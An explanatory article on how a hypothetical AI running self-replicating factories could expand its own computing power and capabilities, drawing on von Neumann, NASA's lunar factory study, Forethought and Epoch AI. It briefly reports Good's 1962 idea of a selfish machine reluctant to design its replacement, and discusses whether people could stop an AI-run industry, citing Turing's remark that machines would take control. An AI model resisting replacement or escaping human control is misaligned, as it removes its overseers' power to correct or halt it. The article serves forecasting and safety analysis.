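# Self-replicating industry and artificial superintelligence: how an AI that builds its own factories could expand its own capabilities

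## What is a terraforming AI, and how could it become superintelligent?

A terraforming AI is a hypothetical AI system that reshapes the surface of a planet on an industrial scale, on Earth or elsewhere. It might, for example, direct robots to build a power plant and a chip factory. The plant would power the factory, and the chips would go into data centres that run more copies of the AI and train a better version of it. The better version would design the next power plant and chip factory, which the robots could build faster or more cheaply. After enough repetitions, the planet would have far more industry, and the AI running it would be far more capable than the original. No such system exists. Whether one could, and how fast it would grow, depends a good deal on whether it can repeat this cycle without people.

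The term "terraforming AI" has no settled use in the forecasting literature. When "terraforming" appears in writing about AI, it usually has its older meaning of making another planet fit for humans. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), for example, mentions it as a job for which people would need machines that can repair and preserve themselves. Researchers who study how AI could expand its own capabilities by building factories speak of an "industrial explosion" or "self-replicating machines". Some speak of a "full-stack intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its software, chip design and chip production all at once.

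### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with a 2014 book, and Brundage (2015) defines it in much the same way in a review of that book. Because the definition covers only intellectual tasks, an AI could be superintelligent without controlling any robots. A robot-run industry could also grow for a long time under an AI no smarter than a good engineer, so it takes a further argument to show that building factories would lead to superintelligence.

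That argument rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more capable AI that is then better at developing AI. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, counts an improvement as recursive only if it makes the system better at improving itself. A program that runs faster because it has more memory doesn't qualify; it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. By this test, building any number of identical chip factories is not recursive self-improvement unless the AI uses the new chips to develop better software, chips or factories.

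Even a program that works on itself can run out of improvements almost at once. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 percent more efficient and the next 3 percent, and a few passes later there is nothing left to gain. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) surveyed self-improvement loops built around language models and found that most level off quickly. They also judged that no deployed system had convincingly improved its own ability to improve. Several of the studies they relied on tested models from 2023 and 2024, so the finding may apply less well to the newest systems.

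An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use the term more broadly, for any chain of events by which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Their definition doesn't require recursive self-improvement, so it would include a single great leap that then stopped. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, is closer to the usual sense and describes each generation of machines creating a more intelligent one.

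Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. An AI developer that doubles its chips and cuts the computation its software needs to a third has six times the effective compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, applies the idea to the training of leading models. The raw computation in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these increased effective compute more than tenfold a year. Making more chips requires new buildings, while improving algorithms does not, so an AI with its own factories would have an advantage over one that can only rewrite its code.

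An industrial explosion, the physical counterpart of an intelligence explosion, is a rapid rise in output once machines can build all the machines, including their own replacements. Factories already make parts for other factories, but the world's stock of machines has not exploded. Forethought attributes this to machines always having needed people to work alongside them. A workshop with ten machinists gains little from an eleventh lathe. If robots and AI could do the machinists' jobs too, along with the mining, the assembly and the construction of new workshops, the number of workers would no longer limit output.

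Industry can replicate itself without any single robot being able to copy itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, predicts that factories will be able to self-replicate only as a group, with each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. It also predicts that the industrial explosion will begin after the intelligence explosion and move more slowly at first. This is because office work and programming provide plenty of data to learn from and involve no physical friction, and a developer can run millions of copies of a newly trained AI immediately, whereas building millions of robots takes years. If that order is right, the AI might already be superintelligent, or nearly so, by the time it reshapes much land. The factories would then increase its intelligence further by supplying more energy and chips.

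### Steady growth and accelerating growth

The doubling time of a growing quantity is the time it takes to double. It equals 0.69/*g* at a continuous growth rate *g*, so an economy that grows 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. According to Forethought, the number of robots in the world last doubled in six years, or roughly 12 percent growth a year.

Growth is exponential, in the strict sense, when its doubling time stays the same. A stock of robots that doubles every year goes from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000, and it will still be doubling every year when it passes a billion. Machines that copy themselves without getting any better should multiply this way. If they also become easier to make, the doubling time shrinks. In Forethought's simple model, robots that are twice as easy to make multiply twice as fast.

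Forethought guesses that the doubling time halves after every one to five doublings. Three would match an estimate for the economy as a whole, but that estimate is a loose guide to what robots would do, because it comes from an economy in which human researchers were finding improvements the entire time. If the number is three and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three would take six months each, the three after that would take three months each, and so on.

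| Size of the stock, relative to the start | Years needed if the doubling time stays at one year | Years needed if the doubling time halves after every three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1 |
| 8 times | 3 | 3 |
| 64 times | 6 | 4.5 |
| 512 times | 9 | 5.25 |
| 4,096 times | 12 | 5.6 |
| About 1 billion times | 30 | Just under 6 |

For three years the two columns are the same, so an observer who only counted robots could not tell which kind of growth was happening. Three years later, the accelerating stock has grown beyond the table's range. All its further doublings, however many there are, take no more than six years in total.

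Steady growth follows the equation d*X*/d*t* = *gX*, where *X* is the stock and *g* is fixed. If *g* rises with the stock, say as *g* = *aX*<sup>*b*</sup> with *b* greater than zero, then *X* becomes infinite at a finite date. (The table moves in steps, but it corresponds to a *b* of one third.) Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before that date, because the machines run short of something or can't be made any faster. The equation can't be used to predict when this happens.

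Writers do not always use "explosion" to mean this kind of growth. The statistician I. J. Good, who named the intelligence explosion, had earlier predicted an "explosive" development of science, and explained in a note that he meant development far faster than any science had developed before. Steady growth with a short enough doubling time would fit that definition.

### Good's argument, and the builder it leaves out

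Good was describing the mechanism by 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The classic statement is Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most later writers date to 1965. The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it should be able to design something better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough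 to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument supports a better second machine more strongly than it supports an intelligence explosion, because each machine might improve on the last by less and less. In the version Yampolskiy reports, Chalmers states the premise an explosion needs, which is that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next generation. Good does not argue for that premise, and Yampolskiy lists as an open problem the more basic question of whether any system can deliberately invent something more capable than itself.

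An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), better explains why Good was so confident. He supposed that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but adding a small percentage to that price would buy "the baby Newton and better". People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

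The machine in Good's 1965 argument designs other machines, but no step in the argument has anybody digging up copper, pouring concrete or running a chip factory. Good wrote in the opening pages that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines", but did not say who would build them. Good came closest to this question in the 1962 essay, which considers a selfish machine that would rather not design its own replacement. Good's remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger". Such a machine is already close to a terraforming AI, but it still needs somebody to supply the extra parts.

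Good's argument needs no builder as long as there are better programs to find, because a better program can run on the same computers as the old one. Once an improvement requires new hardware, progress can go only as fast as construction. If an AI could design a new chip factory in a day but construction crews needed two years to build it, each generation would take two years and a day. Making the AI a thousand times faster at design would save less than a day per generation. To shorten each generation further, the AI would have to speed up construction or take it over. The mathematician John von Neumann had already worked on the construction problem in the late 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself.

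### Three meanings of "without human supervision"

An AI that took over construction would work "without human supervision", a phrase with at least three meanings. It can mean that humans do none of the labour, that no human directs the work, or that no human has the power to stop it. These conditions are easy to confuse, but a system can meet one without meeting the others.

An AI could direct a very large industrial build-up in which people did all the physical work but made none of the important decisions. Forethought expects AI-directed human labour to come before fully automated factories because it needs no advance in robotics. Workers would carry phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch each of them, advise them in real time and coordinate their work with that of thousands of others on the same project. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about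 tenfold, a figure it reached by multiplying three rough guesses.

Good's 1962 essay describes the reverse. The main machines design cheap robots that replace all human labour, and these robots take their orders from people, even though the robots' "brains" are probably inside the main machines.

AI systems can also depend on human labour to different degrees. Yamakawa separates systems that get direct physical help from people, systems that people only supply and operate from a distance, and systems that get no help. A mine with nobody on site can still depend on a control room in another city and a spare part from another continent. Yampolskiy makes a similar distinction for software, calling self-improvement "direct" when the system makes all the changes to itself and "indirect" when, for example, human scientists share the work.

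People's power to stop the system depends partly on whether it needs their labour. Yamakawa points out that while AI needs human physical help, people have bargaining power and may choose to delay the day when it can maintain itself. Electricians it depends on could strike, for example. An industry without workers may still be controllable, since people outside a plant can cut its power line or refuse to sell it parts. And even where a plant has workers, they may be unable to stop it if they need the wages, don't know what they are building, or cannot act together. Good's proviso about docility also concerns control, as does Turing's 1951 remark, recorded in Muehlhauser's timeline, that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control.

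How fast a robot industry grows depends mostly on whether it needs human workers. If it needs none, it would double just as fast under a government ministry as under an AI that answered to nobody, as long as the ministry kept choosing to build more factories and approved them quickly.

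## Can a factory build a copy of itself?

Von Neumann showed that a machine can, in principle, build a complete copy of itself. People commonly thought this was impossible for two reasons. First, a machine that builds from a plan would need a plan of itself, and because the plan is part of the machine, the plan would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Second, machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, as a car plant does when it makes cars.

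### A description with two uses

Von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, answered both objections by keeping the machine and its description apart. His design has four parts, which the biologist Sydney Brenner goes through in an interview for Web of Stories:

- a constructor, A, that builds any machine whose description it receives;
- a copier, B, that duplicates a description without acting on it;
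- a controller, C, that switches the other two on and off in the right order;
- a tape, I, that describes A, B and C and how they fit together.

The controller first feeds the tape to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. It then feeds the same tape to the copier, which makes a second tape. Finally, it puts the second tape into the new machine and turns the machine on. The new machine now has its own tape, so it can repeat the process.

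The tape never has to describe itself, because the copier copies its symbols without interpreting them. The constructor doesn't have to be more complicated than the things it builds, but it needs a longer tape to build something more complicated. Living cells reproduce in much the same way. They use their DNA as instructions for making proteins, then copy it for the new cell.

This settles the logical question but addresses almost none of the engineering, such as mining ore or winding motors. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes the two versions of the machine that von Neumann worked on. In the informal version, the machine floats in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against the tape, throws it back if it is wrong, and tries again. The rigorous version replaces the sea with an endless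 grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, and the machine builds by changing the states of empty squares.

How much a self-copying machine achieves therefore depends on the parts it starts with. The NASA team gave the example of a robot that copies itself by inserting a fuse into a second robot, which someone else has built complete except for that fuse.

Copying alone also doesn't improve the machines. A person or an AI would have to write a better tape. A change to the tape would pass to every later machine, but von Neumann did little work on whether successive generations could get better.

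### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA team tried to work out how a machine could make its own parts from raw soil. Its factory would begin as a "seed" that a spacecraft delivers to the Moon. Paving robots would melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs, and mining robots would dig up soil around the edge. Other machines would extract chemical elements from the soil, turn them into parts and assemble the parts, all under a roof of solar cells. The unpacked seed would be a disc 120 metres across. It could expand outwards or build new seeds to send elsewhere.

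| Quantity | Figure in the study | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the seed | 100 tonnes | An assumption, which the team checked against a rough estimate of 63 to 146 tonnes |
| Time to produce its own mass | One working year | An assumption |
| Power | 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts | The sum of the team's estimates for each subsystem |
| Closure | 90 to 96 percent | Earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves |
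| Likely imports | Microelectronics, ball bearings, precision instruments | The team's examples of what might fill the remaining 4 to 10 percent |

The team chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) also reports. The later estimate is a range that includes the assumed mass, but the team called its numbers crude. The study's table also lists 3 tonnes of equipment for making electronics in brackets and leaves it out of the total. That figure looks far too low by present standards, since a single machine for printing the most advanced chips weighs more than the whole seed.

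A "working year" in the study's growth table lasts two calendar years, presumably because solar cells produce no power during the lunar night. The first working year is spent on setup. If each seed then builds one copy per working year, there are 512 seeds after ten working years. Yet according to the study, output could reach about a million tonnes a year in ten years, which would require about 12,000 seeds.

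The larger number is based on all the seeds working together on each new one. Two seeds finish the next copy in half a year, three in a third of a year, and every copy starts helping as soon as it is ready. Reaching *N* seeds then takes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N* working years, a sum that grows like the natural logarithm of *N*. The doubling time falls from one working year to about 0.69. After ten working years there are 24 times as many machines, though they are no more productive than before.

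### Closure, and the parts that a factory must import

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and know-how that a self-copying system can supply. A factory may supply a large share of one and a small share of another.

The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of new factory. Between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90 percent of the elements it needed, by weight, but supplying the rest would take much more soil. A factory that used only 18 elements would need 45 kilograms of soil to supply them all, while one that used the 84 elements in the American industrial mix would need almost 3,000. A 100-tonne copy would therefore require 4,500 tonnes of soil in the first case and about 300,000 in the second.

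A factory that has the right elements may still be unable to make the right parts. If it can't make a certain bearing, its designers can add a bearing grinder, but the grinder has parts too, and some of those may need further machines. Suppose a factory starts with a list of 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind adds half a new kind to the list on average. The list grows by 500, then 250, then 125, and levels off at 2,000. If each kind adds 0.9 of a new kind on average, the list levels off at 10,000, and if each adds one or more, the list keeps growing without limit.

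Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, suspects that efforts to reach full closure fail at the last 1 percent, because trying to close that gap might create more gaps than it fills. He also points out that nobody has a good theory of how simple a fully closed industry could be. The NASA team likewise left the minimum size unknown. Even a factory that can make every part must make enough of each, and quickly enough, to finish the copy on schedule.

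Know-how includes both the description and the ability to act on it. The description looks manageable, since the team estimated that the data on the seed and a map of its landing site would fit in 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes. Running the factory is harder, because machines jam and parts come out wrong. The team considered having people on Earth do this by remote control. An AI that could do their job would supply the missing know-how, but the factory would still need a source for any parts it couldn't make, such as bearings.

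Even a small gap in closure requires large imports once the factory starts to multiply. After ten doublings, a 100-tonne seed becomes 102,400 tonnes of factory. At 96 percent closure, 4 percent of the 102,300 new tonnes must come from outside, which is about 4,100 tonnes, or 41 times the mass of the seed. Half of these imports go into the last doubling.

The supplier therefore has to grow as fast as the factory. Suppose the factory could double every year but its supplier can deliver only 100 tonnes a year. The first five doublings happen on time, but the sixth needs 128 tonnes from the supplier and runs late. From then on, the factory can add no more than 2,500 tonnes a year, however large it gets, so its growth is no longer exponential.

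Percentages by weight also make the problem look easier than it is, because the parts a factory would import tend to be light but very hard to make. This is especially true of chips, which come from one of the most complex supply chains in the world. A factory that makes 96 percent of its own mass but no chips would still depend on imported chips to control its robots.

### A machine shop in a shed

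A more recent proposal allows imports but aims to keep them few and cheap. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Carl Feynman (2024) describes a metal shed about one metre on each side that weighs about 50 kilograms. It contains a small two-armed robot, a lathe, a milling machine, an oven for hardening steel and other workshop tools, all about one-fifth of normal size. An AI in a distant data centre runs the robot. The owner supplies a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, which the robot turns into a second shed in about five weeks.

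Feynman reached the five weeks in a few steps:

1. He took the price of the tools in an ordinary machine shop, subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as wages. This gave about a year for one machinist to build another shop. A professional machinist agreed, which he counts as weak evidence.
2. He divided by five for the smaller size. A cutter moving at its usual speed crosses a part one-fifth as long in one-fifth of the time.
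3. He divided by four because a robot doesn't sleep or go home.
4. He multiplied by two because the robot is clumsier than a person.

The result is a tenth of a year. It would be six months without the miniaturisation, or if the robot, still in a miniature shop, took ten times as long as a person instead of twice as long. This clumsiness factor is a guess, and of all the factors it depends most on how good robots become. Feynman also admits that he may have overlooked some highly productive machine that toolmakers rely on.

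The five weeks cover only the cutting, hardening and assembly, not the time other factories spend making the castings, motor magnets and chips in the package. By weight, Feynman puts the shed's inputs at 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else, including all the electronics. He scaled these shares from the American economy, which imports many of its chips, rather than adding them up from a parts list for the shed.

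He later reduces the imports to a "starter pack" of about one kilogram, with local steel mills and windmills providing the rest. One kilogram matches the 2 percent but leaves out roughly 3 kilograms of lubricant. His plan calls for a billion sheds on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic within about three years, which would require a million tonnes of starter packs from outside. A kilogram of starter pack would probably take much more effort to make than a kilogram of steel.

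Modern factories use carbide cutting tools and moulded plastics because these save money. A shed that avoids them to make more of its own parts may work more slowly than the shops whose prices Feynman used for his estimate. Each shed must also be as accurate as the one that built it. Toolmakers can make a precise tool with a less precise one, but the robot would have to do this in every generation, or the errors would build up.

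### One machine or many factories

Feynman guesses that a steel mill can't sensibly melt less than a cubic metre of steel at a time, enough for about 100 sheds, and that one such mill could keep up with demand from 15,000 sheds. The sheds would share the mill and the windmills that power them, so the whole settlement would multiply, rather than a single shed.

Forethought and other current authors mean this kind of collective copying when they write about self-replicating industry. In a network, no single plant needs high closure. A plant that makes only ball bearings can buy its grinders from another plant, which buys bearings from it. The network is closed if it needs nothing from outside. The world economy is already closed in this sense, as long as people do their share of the work. Feynman calls it the smallest technological system that can physically reproduce itself.

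Industry on Earth already makes all its own parts, so for an AI on Earth the question is whether machines can take over the work people do. The AI would not have to fit a complete industry into 100 tonnes, but it would still have to make enough of everything. If chip factories took four years to double and every other kind of factory took one, the supply of finished robots would soon double only every four years, unless designers found a way to use fewer chips in each robot.

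### What people have built so far

The NASA team proposed developing a self-copying factory in four phases, each more demanding than the last:

- **Phase A:** A robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts and gives it a copy of its program. The new robot must then do the same.
- **Phase B:** The robot also assembles useful products from finished parts.
- **Phase C:** The robot receives only bars, sheets and ingots of metal, so it must also make the machines that make its parts.
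- **Phase D:** The robot receives only ores, minerals and soil.

No known machine has completed Phase C. According to Feynman, self-reproducing machines have existed since the 1950s, but they need complex manufactured parts and do nothing particularly useful. They belong at the bottom of NASA's scale. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, prints many of the plastic parts for another RepRap, but a person has to buy the motors, metal rods and circuit boards and assemble the new printer.

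Some commercial machine shops can cut metal for hours with nobody present, though they don't try to copy themselves. Méca-Précis, a French firm that makes parts for aircraft and satellites, ran several of its machining centres through the night. ETMM's *Méca-Précis optimises control processes using robotic measurement cells* reports that the firm's two inspectors could not keep up with the parts. Checking a pin took one minute, but there could be 300 pins to check, and a complex satellite part could take up to 80 hours.

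Méca-Précis has since installed a robotic cell to do the measuring, but setting it up took a good deal of human work. The cell arrived less than a year after the first meeting with its suppliers, and programming, testing and adjusting it took another six months, according to Industry EMEA, which carried the same article. The firm still employs 45 people for its 25 machine tools (Robotics and Automation News, 2026).

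## How would more factories make an AI more capable?

More factories make an AI more capable if they increase the computation it can use. Mines supply copper, silicon and dozens of other elements, and power plants supply electricity. Chip factories, known as fabs, turn the materials into processors. Builders then install the processors in data centres, where the AI runs on them.

A new one-gigawatt power plant could run roughly 900,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. This estimate is based on OpenAI's data centres, which had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, converts that capacity to the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. The AI would have to wait for the extra computing power, since a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends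 in AI* (2026). It would also have to expand everything together. If it doubled its chips but not its power supply, half the chips would sit idle.

If an AI's robots built a million houses, industry would grow, but the AI would be no more intelligent because it would still be running on the same chips. It could sell the houses to buy more chips, but if the world's fabs were already at full capacity, it would only be taking chips from other buyers. Robots that build more robots help only if some of the new robots build fabs, power plants or something else the AI needs to think or learn.

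Laboratories belong on that list because an AI can't work out everything by calculation. For example, it may have to make a new chip material and heat it to find out how long it lasts. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI agents each tested ways of training their own physical robot and copied methods that had worked for other agents. With more pairs of agents and robots, they found a reliable method much faster.

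### What extra computing buys

An AI with more chips can train a larger model, run more experiments, run more copies of itself, or spend more computation on each problem. It has to divide the chips among these uses, and the evidence on how much each use improves its capabilities is stronger for some than for others.

The evidence is strongest for larger training runs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among the best models, training computation explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Across all the models, ten times the computation multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent, and a score of 90 percent to about 95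 percent.

A larger training run does not always produce a better model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, the further training in skills such as reasoning that a model gets after learning from a large amount of text. New post-training methods let a smaller model match a larger one. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to apply these methods to larger models later, which would make training runs grow again.

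More chips may also make existing algorithms more valuable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two innovations could account for most of the improvement in algorithms between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save a larger share of the computation in large training runs than in small ones. This finding relies partly on extrapolation, but if it is right, some apparent progress in software is due to having more chips.

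Developers also use a great deal of computing for experiments. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs of released models took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on computing in 2024. The figures for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12 and 23 percent. The rest went on work such as trial runs, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. The companies evidently think this work is worth paying for, but the figures don't measure how much faster research would go with twice the computing.

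That depends on whether good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They might choose their experiments more carefully, or test ideas on small models first. But if ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, they will still need large experiments. To investigate this, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how four leading developers divided their resources between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to staff.

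Two economic models of how easily AI developers can substitute computing for staff gave opposite results. When the measure was raw computation, developers appeared to substitute easily. For each 1 percent that staff became more expensive relative to computing, the ratio of computing to staff rose by about 2.6 percent. When the measure was how many experiments a developer could run at close to the size of its largest AI models, that figure was about zero, which implies that researchers can't replace experiments at all. In this second model, experiments grow along with the AI models, so a developer with ten times the chips that also trains models ten times as large can run no more of these experiments than before.

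Both results rest on only 27 observations and assume that research computing was always one-third of training computing at every developer. That ratio comes from a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, but Denain and Wu's estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing that year as on final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that both results could be wrong if it changed a lot. If the second model is right, an AI that can't get more chips will eventually be limited by the number of experiments it can run, however clever it becomes, and building fabs would remove that limit.

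More chips would also let the AI put more copies of itself to work. In *Agensh* (2026), teams of AI agents had six hours to reproduce complex pieces of software. A single agent's version passed 19 percent of the tests on average, and a team of 128 passed 29 percent. On one of the five tasks, reproducing a document converter called pandoc, the researchers also tried a team of 1,024:

| Agents working on pandoc | Tests passed |
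|---|---|
| 1 | 34 percent |
| 128 | 51 percent |
| 1,024 | 55 percent |

The last eightfold increase in agents added only 4 percentage points. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compared 260 arrangements of agents, also found that coordination brought diminishing returns once a single agent was good enough at the task. Much larger teams have produced important results, though. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), OpenAI had roughly 10,000 agents working at once to produce its proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids. Human researchers chose which version of the problem each group of agents worked on and passed insights between groups. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so it is hard to tell how much the number of agents helped.

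Adding agents brings diminishing returns when they share one task, but a thousand copies working on unrelated tasks could do close to a thousand times the work of one. The number of copies can also grow faster than the number of chips, because developers find ways to run each copy with less computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold.

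However, extra copies can't help with a task that none of them can do. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) criticises growth models that treat many weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. Such a model implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To do a task that is beyond all its copies, an AI would have to use some of its new chips to develop a better AI model.

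The remaining option is to use more computation on each problem, by letting the AI reason for longer and try again when it fails. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with 10 to 1,000 times the usual computation budget. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budget on advanced mathematics, expert questions and command-line tasks, but rose less on some other benchmarks. With large budgets, newer models usually scored higher than older ones. In many of the tests, the model found out whether each answer was correct, which an AI working on an unsolved problem often could not do.

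Extra computation helps less if the AI starts with a poor plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents trying to improve other AI models. On school mathematics problems, about 90 percent of the improvement came in the first half of the budget. The remaining 11 million tokens (words or pieces of words) added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents used the extra computation to refine their original plan when they needed a different one.

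In many of these studies, each tenfold increase in resources improves performance by about as much as the last one, or less. *AIRA_2* (2026) builds diminishing returns into its formula for predicting how well AI research agents perform with more agents or more time. If an AI's chip stock grew exponentially, its test scores might therefore rise steadily rather than accelerate. Something like this has already been happening. Training computation has grown fivefold a year on its long-run trend, while the best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. But a point on the index has no fixed practical meaning, so steady progress in points could still mean accelerating progress in research.

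### Three feedback loops

As an AI became more capable, it could also improve the process that supplies its computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three feedback loops by which this might happen.

| Feedback loop | What AI would automate | Main delay | Expected order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research and engineering at AI developers | About three months to train a new leading model, but less to improve an existing one | First |
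| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them | Months to introduce the technology into fabs, and many more to print a stock of new chips | Second |
| Chip production | All the labour of building and running fabs, including mining and transport | Years to build new fabs | Third |

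The loops multiply one another's effects. If an AI doubles the efficiency of its software, the performance of each chip and the number of chips, its effective compute rises eightfold. A better chip design can therefore increase the effective compute gained from every fab the AI builds.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect software to come first because AI developers can observe their own work, generate training data from it and test changes on computers. Chip research happens at other companies, often depends on skills that experienced researchers pass on to apprentices, and needs physical experiments. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly. The order could be less clear-cut in practice because each loop includes both quick and slow jobs. For example, a fab can often start printing a new Nvidia design right away, but a better ASML machine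 has to be built and installed first.

As later loops join the earlier ones, they could produce three kinds of intelligence explosion.

| Kind of explosion | Loops involved | Chance that progress would accelerate | Where it would probably happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About 50 percent | The United States |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | About 75 percent | The United States and allies with chip industries, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
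| Full-stack | All three | About 90 percent | Many countries, possibly including China and the Gulf states, which can expand industry quickly |

These percentages are the authors' rough judgements. They assume that AI has already taken over all the work in the relevant loops, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war, so they are not the chances that such an explosion will happen.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance that chip production could sustain accelerating progress on its own at about 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for software. The argument is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as resources last, so even a small improvement in the robots would make growth accelerate. In software, better ideas may become too hard to find. Davidson and MacAskill again argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical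 industry than for software in a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?* The full-stack explosion also has the most room to grow, with a rough ceiling on Earth of 10<sup>23</sup> times the starting effective compute, compared with 10<sup>12</sup> for software alone.

How much the factories contribute depends on how far software gets first. Forethought describes three scenarios that it considers fairly plausible:

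- **Gradual:** Software and chip technology are not enough to make progress accelerate. A full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of AI progress from 2020 to 2024, then speeds up as robots build more fabs.
- **Bumpy:** Better software quickly raises effective compute about a thousandfold, then progress slows. Improvements in chip technology and production later speed it up again.
- **Rapid:** Better software raises effective compute at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI then finds ways to build chips and fabs much faster.

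In the gradual scenario, a terraforming AI might be unable to become superintelligent without its factories. In the rapid scenario, it would probably be superintelligent before it had built many. In the bumpy scenario, either could happen, because nobody knows whether a thousandfold increase would be enough.

### How this compares with present growth

Suppose an automated industry doubled the world's stock of AI chips every year. After five years, the stock would be 32 times as large. That is very fast for heavy industry, but the computation used in the largest training runs has recently grown faster. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that this computation was growing about fivefold a year, and its November 2026 update gives the same rate for leading language models. At that rate, training computation grows 32-fold in just over two years.

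That comparison is between the world's whole chip stock and the size of individual training runs. The total computing power of the world's AI chips is a closer match for the chip stock, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. At that pace, a 32-fold increase would take a little over three years.

Chips also keep improving. Each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If the automated industry doubled its output of chips every year and each chip improved at that rate, total computing power would roughly triple every year, which is little faster than people expanded it in 2025.

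People can't keep up that pace indefinitely, because part of it comes from changes they can make only once, such as moving to longer training runs. Epoch AI found that the time spent training leading models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If a run would take more than about nine months, however, a developer may do better to start it later with better chips and methods. If the trend continued, developers would reach that limit around 2027.

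Leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, faster than the world total. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, and theirs quadruples every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, their computing power could grow only slightly faster than the world total.

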